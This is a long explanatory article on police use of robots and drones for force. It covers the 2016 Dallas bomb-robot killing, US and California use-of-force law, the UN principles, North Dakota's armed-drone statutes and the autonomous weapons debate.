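# Police robots and lethal force: the cases, the laws and the autonomous weapons debate

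## Police robots and the law on police force

A police robot is a ground machine or drone that police operate from a distance. Police mostly use robots to look at something before anyone approaches it, such as an abandoned bag or the inside of a house where an armed man has barricaded himself. Occasionally they have used them to apply force. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive that a bomb-disposal robot carried to him, and since 2025 security forces in Haiti have attacked gangs with explosive drones. Cities, states and manufacturers have tried to write rules for such uses. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade on the related subject of autonomous weapons, which select targets without human involvement.

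In nearly all the police cases so far, people steered the robot and decided to use force, so the general law on police force governs these cases. Judges, legislators and UN delegates wrote that law for officers with guns, and none of its main standards mentions robots.

### The machines

Police bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and the machines became common in the early 2000s, according to the roboticist Robin Murphy, cited in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025). The Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, the model that Dallas police used, is typical of the older kind. It weighs about 800 pounds, moves on wheels and tracks at up to 3.5 miles an hour, climbs stairs, and has a long arm with a rotating gripper. The operator works from a console with a 15-inch screen that shows video from four colour cameras, and can talk with people near the robot through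 a two-way audio system. Commands travel by radio or through a cable up to 2,000 feet long.

Spot, a newer kind of police robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, walks on four legs, climbs stairs and opens doors. It weighs 75 pounds. By November 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (the police units that handle armed standoffs) in the United States and Canada were using it, Kelly reports. An operator guides it with a tablet that resembles a game controller and watches live video from its cameras, which other officers can follow on larger screens nearby. Prices start at around $100,000, and the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 each for two with add-ons. In 2024 that force sent a Spot after a man in Hyannis who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The operator cornered the man with the robot, which surprised him and held his attention,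 and police then used tear gas to arrest him. In Kelly's account, the robot carried no weapon.

Police also fly drones, mainly to see a scene from above. A Massachusetts trooper who operates Spot, a walking robot, told Kelly that its battery lasts about an hour and a half, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone, and that it can often go places that many drones cannot.

A bomb robot needs very little alteration to carry a weapon. The arm that removes a suspect package can also place an explosive beside someone. The Mark V-A1 accepts mounts for a shotgun, which police can use to break through doors or fire less-lethal rounds, and for a grenade launcher. (Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets, are meant to incapacitate people without killing them, though they sometimes do kill.) Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US federal agency, recently spent around $78,000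 on a Canadian robot that can release smoke bombs. Some police robots can also carry explosive charges for breaching walls and doors, as the San Francisco police acknowledged in WSKG's *San Francisco considers allowing law enforcement robots to use lethal force*, an NPR report from 2022. Such a charge becomes a bomb when placed next to a person. Whether a robot is a weapon depends on what officers load onto it and where they drive it, which is one reason rules that ban "armed robots" as a category of equipment have trouble covering the practice.

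How well the operator can perceive the scene matters as much as what the robot can carry. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who studies robotics, told NPR that police find it very difficult to understand a situation well enough from a distance to know when to use force. Cameras and a microphone let an operator observe from safety, but they do not necessarily give a good view.

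### Who decides: three degrees of machine independence

In remote operation, a person steers the robot and decides whether and when to use any weapon on it. WSKG quotes Paul Scharre, who helped create US policy on autonomous weapons in war, as saying that the robots American police owned in 2022 were remotely operated.

Under supervised automation, a machine does part of a task by itself while a person watches and can step in. Spot uses its sensors to do some of the navigation and mapping, and it can do certain jobs, such as checking equipment or detecting gas leaks, without anyone at the controls. During a police operation, the operator makes the decisions.

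Weapons that select their own targets are a separate issue. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, described them in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". Most writers still use a definition of autonomous weapons close to his.

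These degrees describe tasks, and a single machine can have different degrees for different tasks. A robot that walks a building by itself may have no weapon, while police used the Dallas robot, which moved only when an officer moved it, to kill a man. The law on force is concerned with how the decision to use the weapon is made. A weapon that picks a target and fires unless a watching officer stops it is harder to classify. A person supervises it, but it is autonomous by Heyns's wording because it needs no further human action to fire. Draft treaty texts differ on how much supervision amounts to "human control".

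Police departments have some reason to automate a robot's movement, since steering a heavy machine through a cluttered flat by video is slow, but that reason doesn't apply to choosing whom to shoot.

### The American constitutional test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people. A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue officials who violate constitutional rights, and most of the law on police force comes from such suits.

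The rule on deadly force by police starts with the case of Edward Garner. One night in October 1974, a Memphis officer, Elton Hymon, answered a report of a prowler and saw Garner at the foot of a fence. Hymon was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed and took him to be 17 or 18. When Garner began to climb, Hymon, convinced he would get away, shot him in the back of the head. Garner was carrying ten dollars and a purse taken from the house. A Tennessee statute allowed the shooting because it let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspect who fled after notice of arrest.

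In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that killing a suspect is a seizure and so must be reasonable. An officer may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if nothing less will prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause, meaning solid factual grounds, to think the suspect presents "a significant threat of death or serious physical injury" to the officer or anyone else. The officer must give a warning first where feasible. Deadly force here means force likely to cause death or serious bodily injury, whatever the officer intended.

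Two parts of the Court's reasoning bear on robots, although neither concerned them. Tennessee had defended its statute with an old common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon. The justices answered that the rule arose when weapons were rudimentary and an officer could kill almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle, at real risk to himself. Police did not carry handguns until the second half of the nineteenth century, and "only then did it become possible to use deadly force from a distance" to catch someone. Handguns therefore made the same rule harsher. A robot increases the distance further and removes most of the officer's remaining risk. The justices also gave weight to police departments' own policies. Only 7.5 percent of the departmental and municipal policies in a 1982 survey explicitly let officers use deadly force against any felon, and the Court treated this as evidence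 that a narrower rule would not severely hamper police work. Courts could one day use local rules on robots as evidence in the same way.

*Garner* concerned deadly force against people running away. Four years later, in a case brought by Dethorne Graham, the Court extended the Fourth Amendment analysis to every kind of police force. Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice to stop an insulin reaction, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in. Other officers handcuffed him, dismissed his friend's explanation and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The officers then learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

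Lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted maliciously. The U.S. Supreme Court dropped that question in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Courts now ask whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and the officer's motives do not matter. They weigh three things in particular, which Police Magazine reproduces from the opinion: how severe the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting arrest or fleeing. They also make allowance for officers who must decide in a split second.

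That allowance fits a robot operator badly. Someone watching a barricaded man on a screen from behind a wall is only loosely on the scene, and often has much longer than a second to decide. Officers usually justify a killing by the danger they felt, but Calo says that if they send in a robot, "no one is actually endangered". A suspect who shoots at the robot, as several have, damages property. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that, under American self-defence law in general, a robot has no right to preserve itself in the way a human does. Their examples are nervous pedestrians and robots on the pavement, but the principle also applies to a police robot under fire.

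Calo's argument is limited, though, because *Graham* covers threats to "others" as well as to officers. A man with hostages, or with a rifle at a window, endangers people whom the robot does not protect. Shooting at the robot is also evidence that he is armed and willing to fire. Robots therefore remove one common justification for deadly force, the danger to officers, but not the others.

### What *Barnes* changed

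Until 2025 the federal appeals courts disagreed about how much of an encounter a judge should look at. The Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Circuits focused on the moment of the threat, while the others also considered the events that led up to it.

The case that settled the matter arose from a traffic stop over unpaid tolls. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped a car driven by Ashtian Barnes. After less than two minutes of conversation, Felix told Barnes to get out. Barnes restarted the engine, and the car began to move. Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots with his head above the roof and no view inside. Barnes died. The trial court and the Fifth Circuit considered only those two seconds, because their rule made it irrelevant how Felix came to be clinging to the car. They found that an officer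 clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and ruled for Felix.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the approach of looking only at the moment of the threat. A court must consider the "totality of the circumstances", and that inquiry "has no time limit". The moment of the shot will often matter most, but earlier events can make an ambiguous gesture look threatening or innocent. Considering those events can help either side. As an example, the Court cited the police shooting of a driver, which it considered lawful partly because he had just led officers on a five-minute chase at speeds above 100 miles an hour.

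*Barnes* changed which facts courts consider, but not how dangerous a suspect must be before police may kill him. The justices did not decide whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" counts against the officer, because the lower courts had not addressed that question.

The early results are mixed. When the case went back to the Fifth Circuit, the court applied the wider test in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) and ruled for Felix again, reasoning that a fleeing driver had left him only bad options. Barnes's mother then asked the Supreme Court to review the case a second time (Fomby and Fomby, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit again refused to shield an officer who had shot a man with a launcher, explaining that it had never used the moment-of-threat rule in that case. In another police-shooting case, the Fifth Circuit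 (2026) voted nine to eight against a rehearing, and a dissenting judge complained that "instability remains the state of the law".

The change could be large for robots, because police tend to use them in long standoffs. Under a moment-of-threat rule, a court would ask only whether the suspect was dangerous when the operator acted. It may now also consider the hours before that, including any warnings, negotiation or tear gas, and the officers' reasons for sending the robot. In *Barnes*, the Court left open whether officers have created the danger they respond to if they drive an armed robot into a room and the suspect reaches for his gun because of it.

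Qualified immunity is another obstacle for plaintiffs. It protects officials from suits unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Courts usually look for earlier cases with similar facts, and few exist because killings by police robot are rare.

### California's "necessary" test

States may hold their officers to a stricter standard than the Constitution does. California did so after a Sacramento prosecutor declined to charge the officers who killed Stephon Clark. Assembly member Shirley Weber led the effort, and police unions agreed not to actively oppose the negotiated text, according to CalMatters' *Deadly force law finally changed*. The governor approved the bill on 19 August 2019.

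The California Legislature's *AB 392* (2019) changed the test for police use of deadly force from whether it was reasonable to whether it was necessary. Officers may use it "only when necessary in defense of human life", and they must use other available resources and techniques where doing so is reasonably safe and feasible. When it was published, the law review article *Defining Necessary Deadly Force for Police* counted California as one of only two states with such a rule. The legislature has since amended the law, most recently in 2025, but kept the wording about necessity.

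A shot can be reasonable, in that many sensible officers would have fired, but still unnecessary, because another course would also have ended the danger. A department with a robot can use it to look into the room, talk to the suspect, deliver a phone or release gas without exposing an officer, and each of these options makes it harder to call a killing necessary. Scharre told NPR in 2022 that police didn't have to choose between a lethal robot and endangering officers, since they could send in the robot with a weapon that only incapacitates. Defenders of lethal robots reply that some gunmen will go on killing despite all these measures, and that the option should exist for those few cases. The "necessary" test leaves room for that argument, but only if officers are actually facing such a case.

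### The United Nations principles

The main international text on police force is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. It is a set of principles for governments to respect in their own law and practice, not a treaty, and human-rights bodies use it to judge what the right to life requires of police.

Under principle 9, officers may use firearms against people only for a few purposes, chiefly to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means would not work. The principle sets a stricter standard for intentional killing, which is allowed only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". An officer who shoots an attacker in the chest to stop him may know that the shot will probably kill him, but an officer who places a bomb beside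 him and detonates it has, in practice, chosen to kill him and must meet the stricter standard.

Read literally, that sentence covers only firearms, and an explosive on a robot is not a firearm. Exempting explosives would be perverse, since they are harder to confine to one person than a bullet. The general principles would apply in any case. They require police to try non-violent means first as far as possible, keep any force in proportion, minimise injury, and get medical help to anyone they hurt at the earliest possible moment. Principle 10 also requires a clear warning, with time to heed it, unless a warning would endanger someone or be pointless. Principle 2 calls for shields, helmets and bullet-proof vehicles so that police need weapons less. A robot that takes the risk in an officer's place belongs on that list, and by the same reasoning it should reduce the level of force.

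Responsibility also receives more attention than in the American cases. Superiors answer for unlawful force that they knew or should have known about and did not try to stop. Officers who refuse an order to use unlawful force must not be punished for it, and obeying a manifestly unlawful order is no defence. This matters for robots because one person in a command post may well make the decision while another steers the robot from a console.

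Heyns thought the principles were hard to reconcile with remote weapons. His later *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2014) took up unmanned weapons in law enforcement. When he presented it to the General Assembly, he said that a remotely controlled machine "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", which includes keeping force to a minimum and helping people who need it, according to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*. He added that weapons with on-board computers that decide on force were even more problematic. He was right that a robot cannot bandage a wounded person. It is harder to say whether robots lead police to use more force than they otherwise would, since an operator who is in no danger can also wait.

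### One armed man, two bodies of law

The law of armed conflict, which governs war, starts from a different premise than the law on police force. Suppose a man with a rifle has shot two people in an office building and has now stopped. He is alone on the third floor, and officers hold the stairs. They have a robot with an explosive charge, and its operator can see him on camera, sitting against a wall with the rifle across his knees.

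If he is a criminal suspect, whether police may kill him depends heavily on what he is doing at that moment. His crime is extremely severe and he is plainly dangerous, but he is not escaping, and he is not about to shoot anyone whom the officers cannot move out of his way. A lawyer for the police would stress the two people he shot and how quickly he could raise the rifle again, and an American court might accept that argument under *Graham* and *Barnes*. California's test is harder to meet, because police can still wait, talk to him or use tear gas. Under the UN principles, killing him now would be unlawful, since it is not yet strictly unavoidable. That would change within seconds if he stood up and aimed at a crowd in the street, and change back if he then put the rifle down. If police do kill him, they must report it and submit it to independent review.

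If the country is instead in an armed conflict and the man is an enemy fighter, soldiers may send in the same robot without warning, even if he is asleep and poses no threat. They may attack him simply because he is an enemy fighter. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, names distinction and proportionality as the two main rules. Distinction requires the soldiers to make sure that he is a fighter and not a civilian with a rifle. Proportionality requires them to call off the attack if they expect the harm to civilians, such as people in the flat below, to be excessive compared with the military gain. They may not attack him if he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Lawyers dispute whether they must capture him when they could do so without risk.

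Proportionality therefore protects the suspect himself in policing, but in war it protects the civilians around a target, and the target's own death does not count.

A government cannot choose the more permissive law of armed conflict by calling a criminal an enemy. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts, which for fighting between a state and an armed group are usually how intense the fighting is and how organised the group is. The *Basic Principles* also cover soldiers who exercise police powers, and under principle 8 neither political instability nor any other public emergency justifies departing from them.

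Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to comply with either body of law. Speaking for the group, Docherty (2025) told UN delegates in *Statement on Legal Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that human-rights law applies in both war and peace, and that such weapons would end up in law enforcement as well as on the battlefield. Policing is the harder case for a machine because someone has to judge, minute by minute, whether a particular suspect still threatens a life. With a remotely operated robot, a person makes that judgment through a camera. Heyns doubted that this settled the matter. Common Dreams (2014) quotes him asking whether remote-controlled weapons should be "as readily viewed as legal weapons" in policing as they are in armed conflict.

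## North Dakota, 2015: a ban on lethal weapons only

North Dakota was among the first American states to regulate weapons on police drones, in a law that was mainly about privacy. Its sponsor, Rick Becker, a plastic surgeon and Republican state representative, wanted police to get a search warrant before they watched anyone from a drone. The state Senate had rejected his first attempt in 2013, partly because senators thought it premature. Drones were also becoming a local industry. The University of North Dakota taught people to fly them, and the Federal Aviation Administration had picked the state as one of six national test sites.

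Becker tried again in January 2015 with *House Bill No. 1328*. The original version would have barred police drones from carrying any "lethal or nonlethal" weapons, such as firearms, pepper spray, bean bag guns, mace and sound-based weapons.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2015 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2015) show how most of those words disappeared. The sheriff of Grand Forks County opposed the bill, and an economic development group feared that drone companies would blacklist the state. Kim Koppelman, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, invited the police to propose changes. The North Dakota Peace Officers Association, which represents the state's police, redrafted the bill. Its lobbyist, Bruce Burkett, later told senators that 85 percent of the resulting wording came from the police. The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote on 18 February, when the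 majority leader wanted all remaining bills out. The amendment's dozens of small changes included deleting "or nonlethal" and the list of examples. Two members objected that they were being rushed, but the minutes for that day record no remark about weapons.

Becker let the change through. "I wanted the bill to pass at least to require warrants," he said afterwards, as quoted in NPR's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015). He still told a Senate hearing in March that there should be a red line against arming drones at all. The senators' only question about weapons was whether the ban would interfere with dealing with rabid animals. The House had passed the bill 74 to 19, and the Senate passed it 29 to 17 on 2 April, according to LegiScan's *ND HB1328* (2015). It took effect on 1 August.

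### What the statute left open

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1328* (2015), as enacted, bars police agencies from authorising the use of a drone "armed with any lethal weapons". The statute does not define "lethal" or "weapon", and it does not mention less-lethal weapons. Police could put a Taser or tear gas on a drone because nothing prohibited it.

The statute also had no authorisation rule, so a department could leave the decision to use force to whoever held the controls. It set no level of danger that would justify force from a drone and did not require a person to fire the weapon. Its definition of a drone covered any aircraft with nobody aboard who could intervene, whether a person steered it or it flew itself, so a drone that selected its own targets for pepper spray would have been as lawful under this statute as one that an officer controlled. The weapons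 ban did not cover ground robots. The general law on force, including the *Graham* test of reasonableness, still applied in all these cases, but it governs whether a particular use of force was justified, not how a department should organise the decision.

In late August 2015 national news outlets reported the law as the first to legalise armed police drones. Police Magazine's *North Dakota OKs Less-Lethal Drones* (2015) wrongly said that the bill explicitly permitted non-lethal force from drones. Koppelman complained years later that the legislature had done the opposite of what the headlines claimed. He was right about the law, because before 2015 no state statute stopped North Dakota police from arming a drone with a gun. But the headlines had some basis, because a court trying to work out what legislators intended would see that they had considered a ban on less-lethal weapons and struck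 it out.

A Grand Forks Herald survey of state legislation from 2013 to 2015, reprinted in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2017 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2017), found seven states that prohibited some form of armed drone. Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin banned both lethal and less-lethal weapons, while North Dakota banned only lethal ones. Police in the other 43 states could attach at least a less-lethal weapon without breaking a state drone law. North Dakota therefore restricted armed drones more than most states did, but less than the other six states with bans. The survey predates broader bills on armed robots in California and Massachusetts.

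### The arguments over a total ban

Becker's main argument was that the distance created by using a weapon through a drone removes "the ability of the officer to look into the eyes" of the person on the receiving end, as Prairie Public's *House rejects further limits on weaponizing drones* quotes him. He thought that someone making the decision from elsewhere would understand less of the situation and feel less responsible for it. He worried especially about protests, where he wanted officers on the ground and not "disconnected and remote".

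Becker also wanted a statute because department policies can change. Grand Forks County, the only agency in the state with clearance to fly drones in 2015, had barred weapons on them since 2012. Its sheriff, Bob Rost, said his department "wouldn't even think of" arming them. Becker replied that a later sheriff might consider it.

Michael Reitan, the police chief of West Fargo and president of the Peace Officers Association, said that departments with SWAT teams wanted a way to get less-lethal munitions, such as pepper spray, to a barricaded suspect. Koppelman added that if police ever had to disperse a riot with tear gas, a drone might place it more precisely than an officer throwing a canister.

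Reitan has the stronger case. If a man has shut himself in a house with a gun, the alternative to gas from a drone may be officers coming through the door with rifles, which is more dangerous for both him and them. This reasoning does not apply to crowds, where officers rarely have to choose between gas and gunfire, and the gas reaches people who have done nothing. A ban limited to crowds would have met much of Becker's concern without affecting Reitan's example, but none of the North Dakota bills proposed one.

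### The failed bills of 2017 and 2019

In 2017 Becker introduced House Bill 1167 to extend the ban to less-lethal weapons and add a section on civil liability for violations. Jennifer Cook of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported it, arguing that weapons become less accurate with distance and that using them from drones could panic a crowd.

Burkett testified against the bill because of its liability section, which he thought singled out police who had done nothing wrong. He told the committee that he opposed weaponising drones and that his association had no problem with the wider weapons ban. One member asked him whether he recommended cutting the liability section and keeping the ban, but the committee voted 9 to 4 against the whole bill, with one representative calling it "largely a press reaction". The full House rejected it 56 to 36. Koppelman told the chamber that police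 had no intention of using tear gas from drones, but saw no reason to forbid it for ever.

Two years later Becker came back with a bill that dropped the liability section. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1231* made one change, a ban on drones with "any lethal, less lethal, or nonlethal weapons". This time the sheriffs opposed the ban itself. In the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019), Becker asked their representative, Donnell Preskey, what had changed since Rost's assurances. She answered that tear gas and similar tools were options in dangerous situations, and that the sheriffs had missed the 2017 debate because they were busy with a large protest south of Bismarck against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. She also said she did not know much about the use of drones. Becker maintained that only six of the state's 53 sheriffs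 were behind the opposition.

Becker then suggested deleting the word "lethal" from the existing law so that it would cover every weapon, and committee members disagreed about what a weapon was. Becker thought tear gas was one. Terry Jones, who supported the ban, thought it was not, because a weapon fires a projectile. Another member pointed out that the state's definition of a dangerous weapon excludes aerosols containing CS gas, a common tear gas. Asked whether the new wording would let police drop tear gas or smoke bombs, Koppelman said, "I don't think we know." The change failed on a voice vote, the committee recommended against the bill, 8 to 6, and the 2015 wording remained in place.

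### How lethal are less-lethal weapons?

The ban depended on a distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons that nobody had defined, and Becker doubted that it existed. "There is no such thing as non-lethal," he told the 2019 committee. The best-known number in the debate came from The Guardian, which NPR cited in late August 2015 when it reported that police Tasers had killed at least 39 people in the United States so far that year. Cook gave legislators the same number in 2017, but described it as people killed "in conjunction with" police use of Tasers.

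The two descriptions could produce very different totals. Someone who dies after a Taser shock may also have taken drugs, had a weak heart or been held face down by several officers, so a count of every death that followed a shock will be higher than a count of deaths that a medical examiner blamed on the device. NPR does not explain which count The Guardian made. Neither gives the risk of a single use, which also depends on how often officers fired Tasers that year. NPR reports extensive injuries and some deaths from rubber bullets, beanbags and tear-gas canisters but gives no count. These figures and reports do not show which of the weapons is the most dangerous.

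These figures also come from weapons used by officers who were present, and a drone could make some of the dangers worse. An officer with a beanbag gun can aim low, away from the head, but for a drone overhead the easiest targets are the head and shoulders. A person paralysed by a Taser cannot break his fall, and an operator watching through a camera may miss the staircase behind him. Afterwards, there may be no officer close enough to give the prompt medical help that the UN principles call for. A drone could also reduce the harm if the operator used the extra time and safety to wait for a better moment. Police have used armed drones too rarely for anyone to measure which effect is larger.

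### A new law without a known case

No North Dakota agency is known to have used an armed drone. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Dakota becomes first state to legalize weaponized police drones* (2015) reported that Becker knew of no agency that planned to. Burkett told the 2017 committee that he knew of no drones delivering tear gas. By 2025 police in several parts of the state were flying drones. In the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), they describe searching for missing people, recording crash scenes, watching a derailed train and looking into houses before officers went in, but mention no weapons. They were defending their drones against new restrictions and had good reason to stress the harmless uses, and the 2015 law required records of surveillance flights but not of force. Still, an armed flight would have been hard to keep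 quiet in a state that had debated police drones for a decade.

House Bill 1613, by Representative Jared Hendrix, prompted this testimony. The bill at first dealt with arrests, hostage negotiations and traffic, and did not mention weapons. Hendrix then proposed replacing it with a rule on deadly force. Police could use a drone or robot to kill only if deadly force was immediately necessary to prevent death or serious injury and no reasonable alternative existed. A supervising officer would have to approve it, unless an emergency made getting approval unreasonable, and the agency would have to report the case to the attorney general within 24 hours. Officers who broke the rule would be liable for damages.

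The House committee took a simpler approach and extended the 2015 law, including its ban on lethal weapons, to robots. Jesse Jahner, the sheriff of Cass County, was concerned about his region's bomb squad, which has a robot with a "disruptor cannon" for disabling explosives. He described the cannon as a lethal weapon, so under the House version technicians might have had to handle bombs themselves. He also feared that the bill's broad definition of a robot would cover body cameras. TechND, a technology trade group, offered a narrower definition, and the Senate adopted most of it. The final version passed the House 91 to 0 and the Senate 46 to 0. The governor signed it on 28 April 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1613* (2025).

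The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) settles much of what the 2015 law left open. A person must remotely control any less-lethal weapon on a drone or robot, and the weapon must be one that "cannot be activated autonomously". Lethal weapons on drones remain illegal, even where an officer on the spot could lawfully shoot. A robot may use a lethal weapon, also under a person's remote control, to deal with an explosive or another dangerous object. It may also use one against a person to prevent an imminent and substantial risk of death or serious injury, if an officer could legally use lethal force. Before authorising any force, an agency must adopt a policy naming the people who can approve it. Hendrix wanted the approver to be a supervisor, but the law lets each agency choose, so a department could name the operator.

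The law now defines a "robot" as a machine that operates at least partly without real-time human control. Read literally, this excludes a bomb robot that moves only when an officer steers it, like the one in Dallas, so the conditions on lethal weapons would not apply to it. But the definition also includes systems "capable of using force", and a court might read those words to cover a steered robot with a weapon.

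The law also defines the two classes of weapon, but by different standards. A lethal weapon is one "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death", while a less-than-lethal weapon is one that creates no substantial risk of either when a trained person uses it. An explosive charge made for breaching doors fits neither definition, because it is not designed to hurt anyone but could easily kill a person standing beside it. A court would probably call it lethal once officers had rigged it to kill, but the text does not settle the point. Rubber bullets may also fit neither definition. Their makers intend them to incapacitate, so whether they count as less-than-lethal depends on how often they maim or kill when trained officers fire them.

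## Dallas, 2016: a robot delivers an explosive

North Dakota's 2015 law restricted weapons on drones but did not cover ground robots. Less than a year after it took effect, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a man with a ground robot, apparently a first for American police. The Dallas police had no written rule for this and worked out the method that night in about 20 minutes.

### The attack

On 7 July 2016 about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest against the recent police killings of Alton Sterling in Louisiana and Philando Castile in Minnesota. Around 100 officers watched over the march. Shortly before 9 p.m. Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, parked his SUV beside El Centro College and began shooting at the police. He was angry about police killings of Black men and had come to kill officers.

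WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station, reconstructed the night from interviews and from police video it obtained after a dispute of more than two years with the city. Johnson killed Lorne Ahrens, Michael Krol and Patricio Zamarripa near the corner of Lamar and Main Streets. He then came around a pillar and shot Brent Thompson, a transit officer, from behind. Bleeding, he got into the college and climbed to the second floor, where he fired from a window and killed a fifth officer, Michael Smith, in the street below. Nine other officers and two civilians were injured.

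Officers followed his blood up a stairwell and found him around a corner at the end of a narrow hallway. He shouted "No surrender!" and opened fire. His rifle bullets easily went through the drywall, so the officers had almost no cover.

### Four hours of talk

Police negotiators usually talk to a barricaded suspect by phone from a safe room. Larry Gordon, the SWAT team's negotiator, recalled in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026) that he stood about 30 feet from Johnson and kept moving as he spoke so that Johnson could not fire at his voice.

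Johnson gave his name only as X. At first he did not believe that Gordon was Black, but once Gordon convinced him, they talked for four hours with little silence. Johnson said that he had planted bombs, and he taunted the officers to come down the hallway. When Gordon offered him a chance to tell his story to television crews, Johnson replied, "I've said enough with this rifle." According to Police1, the police chief, David Brown, decided at that moment to send in an armed robot.

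Brown told CNN that Johnson had seemed delusional for much of the standoff, laughing, singing and asking how many officers he had shot. But Gordon thought he was "very lucid, very sane, very determined" and concluded that he had come to die. If Gordon was right, a few more hours were less likely to change Johnson's mind.

### The order and the charge

Brown had told the SWAT team to find a way to "neutralize" Johnson without putting more officers in danger, according to *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), an analysis for the US Congress. Matt Banes, then a member of the team, told WFAA that they discussed shooting Johnson with a .50-calibre rifle, as police had done the year before to a man in an armoured vehicle, but thought it too dangerous inside the college. He said rappelling down the building or breaking in through the ceiling would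 have been too dangerous for the officers. They also ruled out waiting, because Johnson could have charged them in the hallway at any time.

Banes's list does not include tear gas, although James notes that some police robots could already deliver it. Gas might have failed, or provoked the charge that the officers feared. But it was the obvious intermediate step, and police have since ended several standoffs by using robots to deliver it.

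Jeremy Borchardt, another member of the tactical team, and some of his colleagues then proposed using the department's bomb-disposal robot, and Brown approved. The police first identified it as a Remotec F-5 and corrected this to the Andros Mark V-A1 on 11 July, according to Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect*. Officers loaded it with a charge of about one pound, made up of the plastic explosive C-4 and detonating cord, according to the department's statement in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). They steadied the charge with a book from the college library.

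The police told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. Gordon kept him talking with open-ended questions while Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway and watched through its camera. Johnson crouched with his rifle up and then, as the robot came closer, almost lay down in front of it. Borchardt thinks Johnson expected officers to rush in behind it.

When the robot was close enough, Borchardt pressed the detonator twice, and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a teammate pressed the backup detonator and the charge exploded, killing Johnson in the early hours of 8 July. If both detonators had failed, a pound of explosive would have been left within reach of an armed man. The robot survived with a damaged arm.

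Brown gave the order, Borchardt steered the robot, and another officer had the backup detonator, so at least three people had a part in the decision and its execution. The robot was remotely operated and did only what they made it do.

Brown told CNN afterwards that his officers had "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes", and the department's records support him. A request for all its training materials on the robot produced 12 pages, according to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. The only actual training material was a seven-slide presentation from April 2003, with nothing about using a robot as a weapon. The slides were older than the robot, which the department acquired in May 2016 by MuckRock's reading of the records, or bought in 2008 for about $150,000 according to Innovate LI's *Northrop Grumman-made robot used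 in Dallas*. The order came from Brown, the department's highest-ranking officer, which is more than many authorisation rules would demand. He gave it because he was involved that night, not because a robot policy required it.

### No charges

Dallas County prosecutors must take every police shooting to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, as the district attorney explained in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. On 31 January 2018, more than 18 months after the attack, the grand jury declined to indict any of the officers. The authorities were still withholding the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

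The grand jury's decision ended the criminal case but gave other departments little guidance. Grand juries do not publish their reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the jurors thought the use of a robot made any difference. Grand juries also do not decide whether a killing met the Fourth Amendment standard, which a court would consider in a civil suit.

### Was the threat imminent?

Two of the three factors in *Graham v. Connor*, the Supreme Court's main case on police force, plainly favoured the police, because Johnson had murdered five people and was resisting arrest with a rifle. *Garner*, the earlier case on deadly force, also calls for a warning where feasible. Officers had told Johnson to drop his gun and come out, but they did not tell him what the robot carried and gave him false information about it. A court would probably have excused that, because a truthful warning would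 have encouraged him to shoot the robot or charge the officers.

The remaining factor is whether he posed an immediate threat, and there are reasonable answers on both sides.

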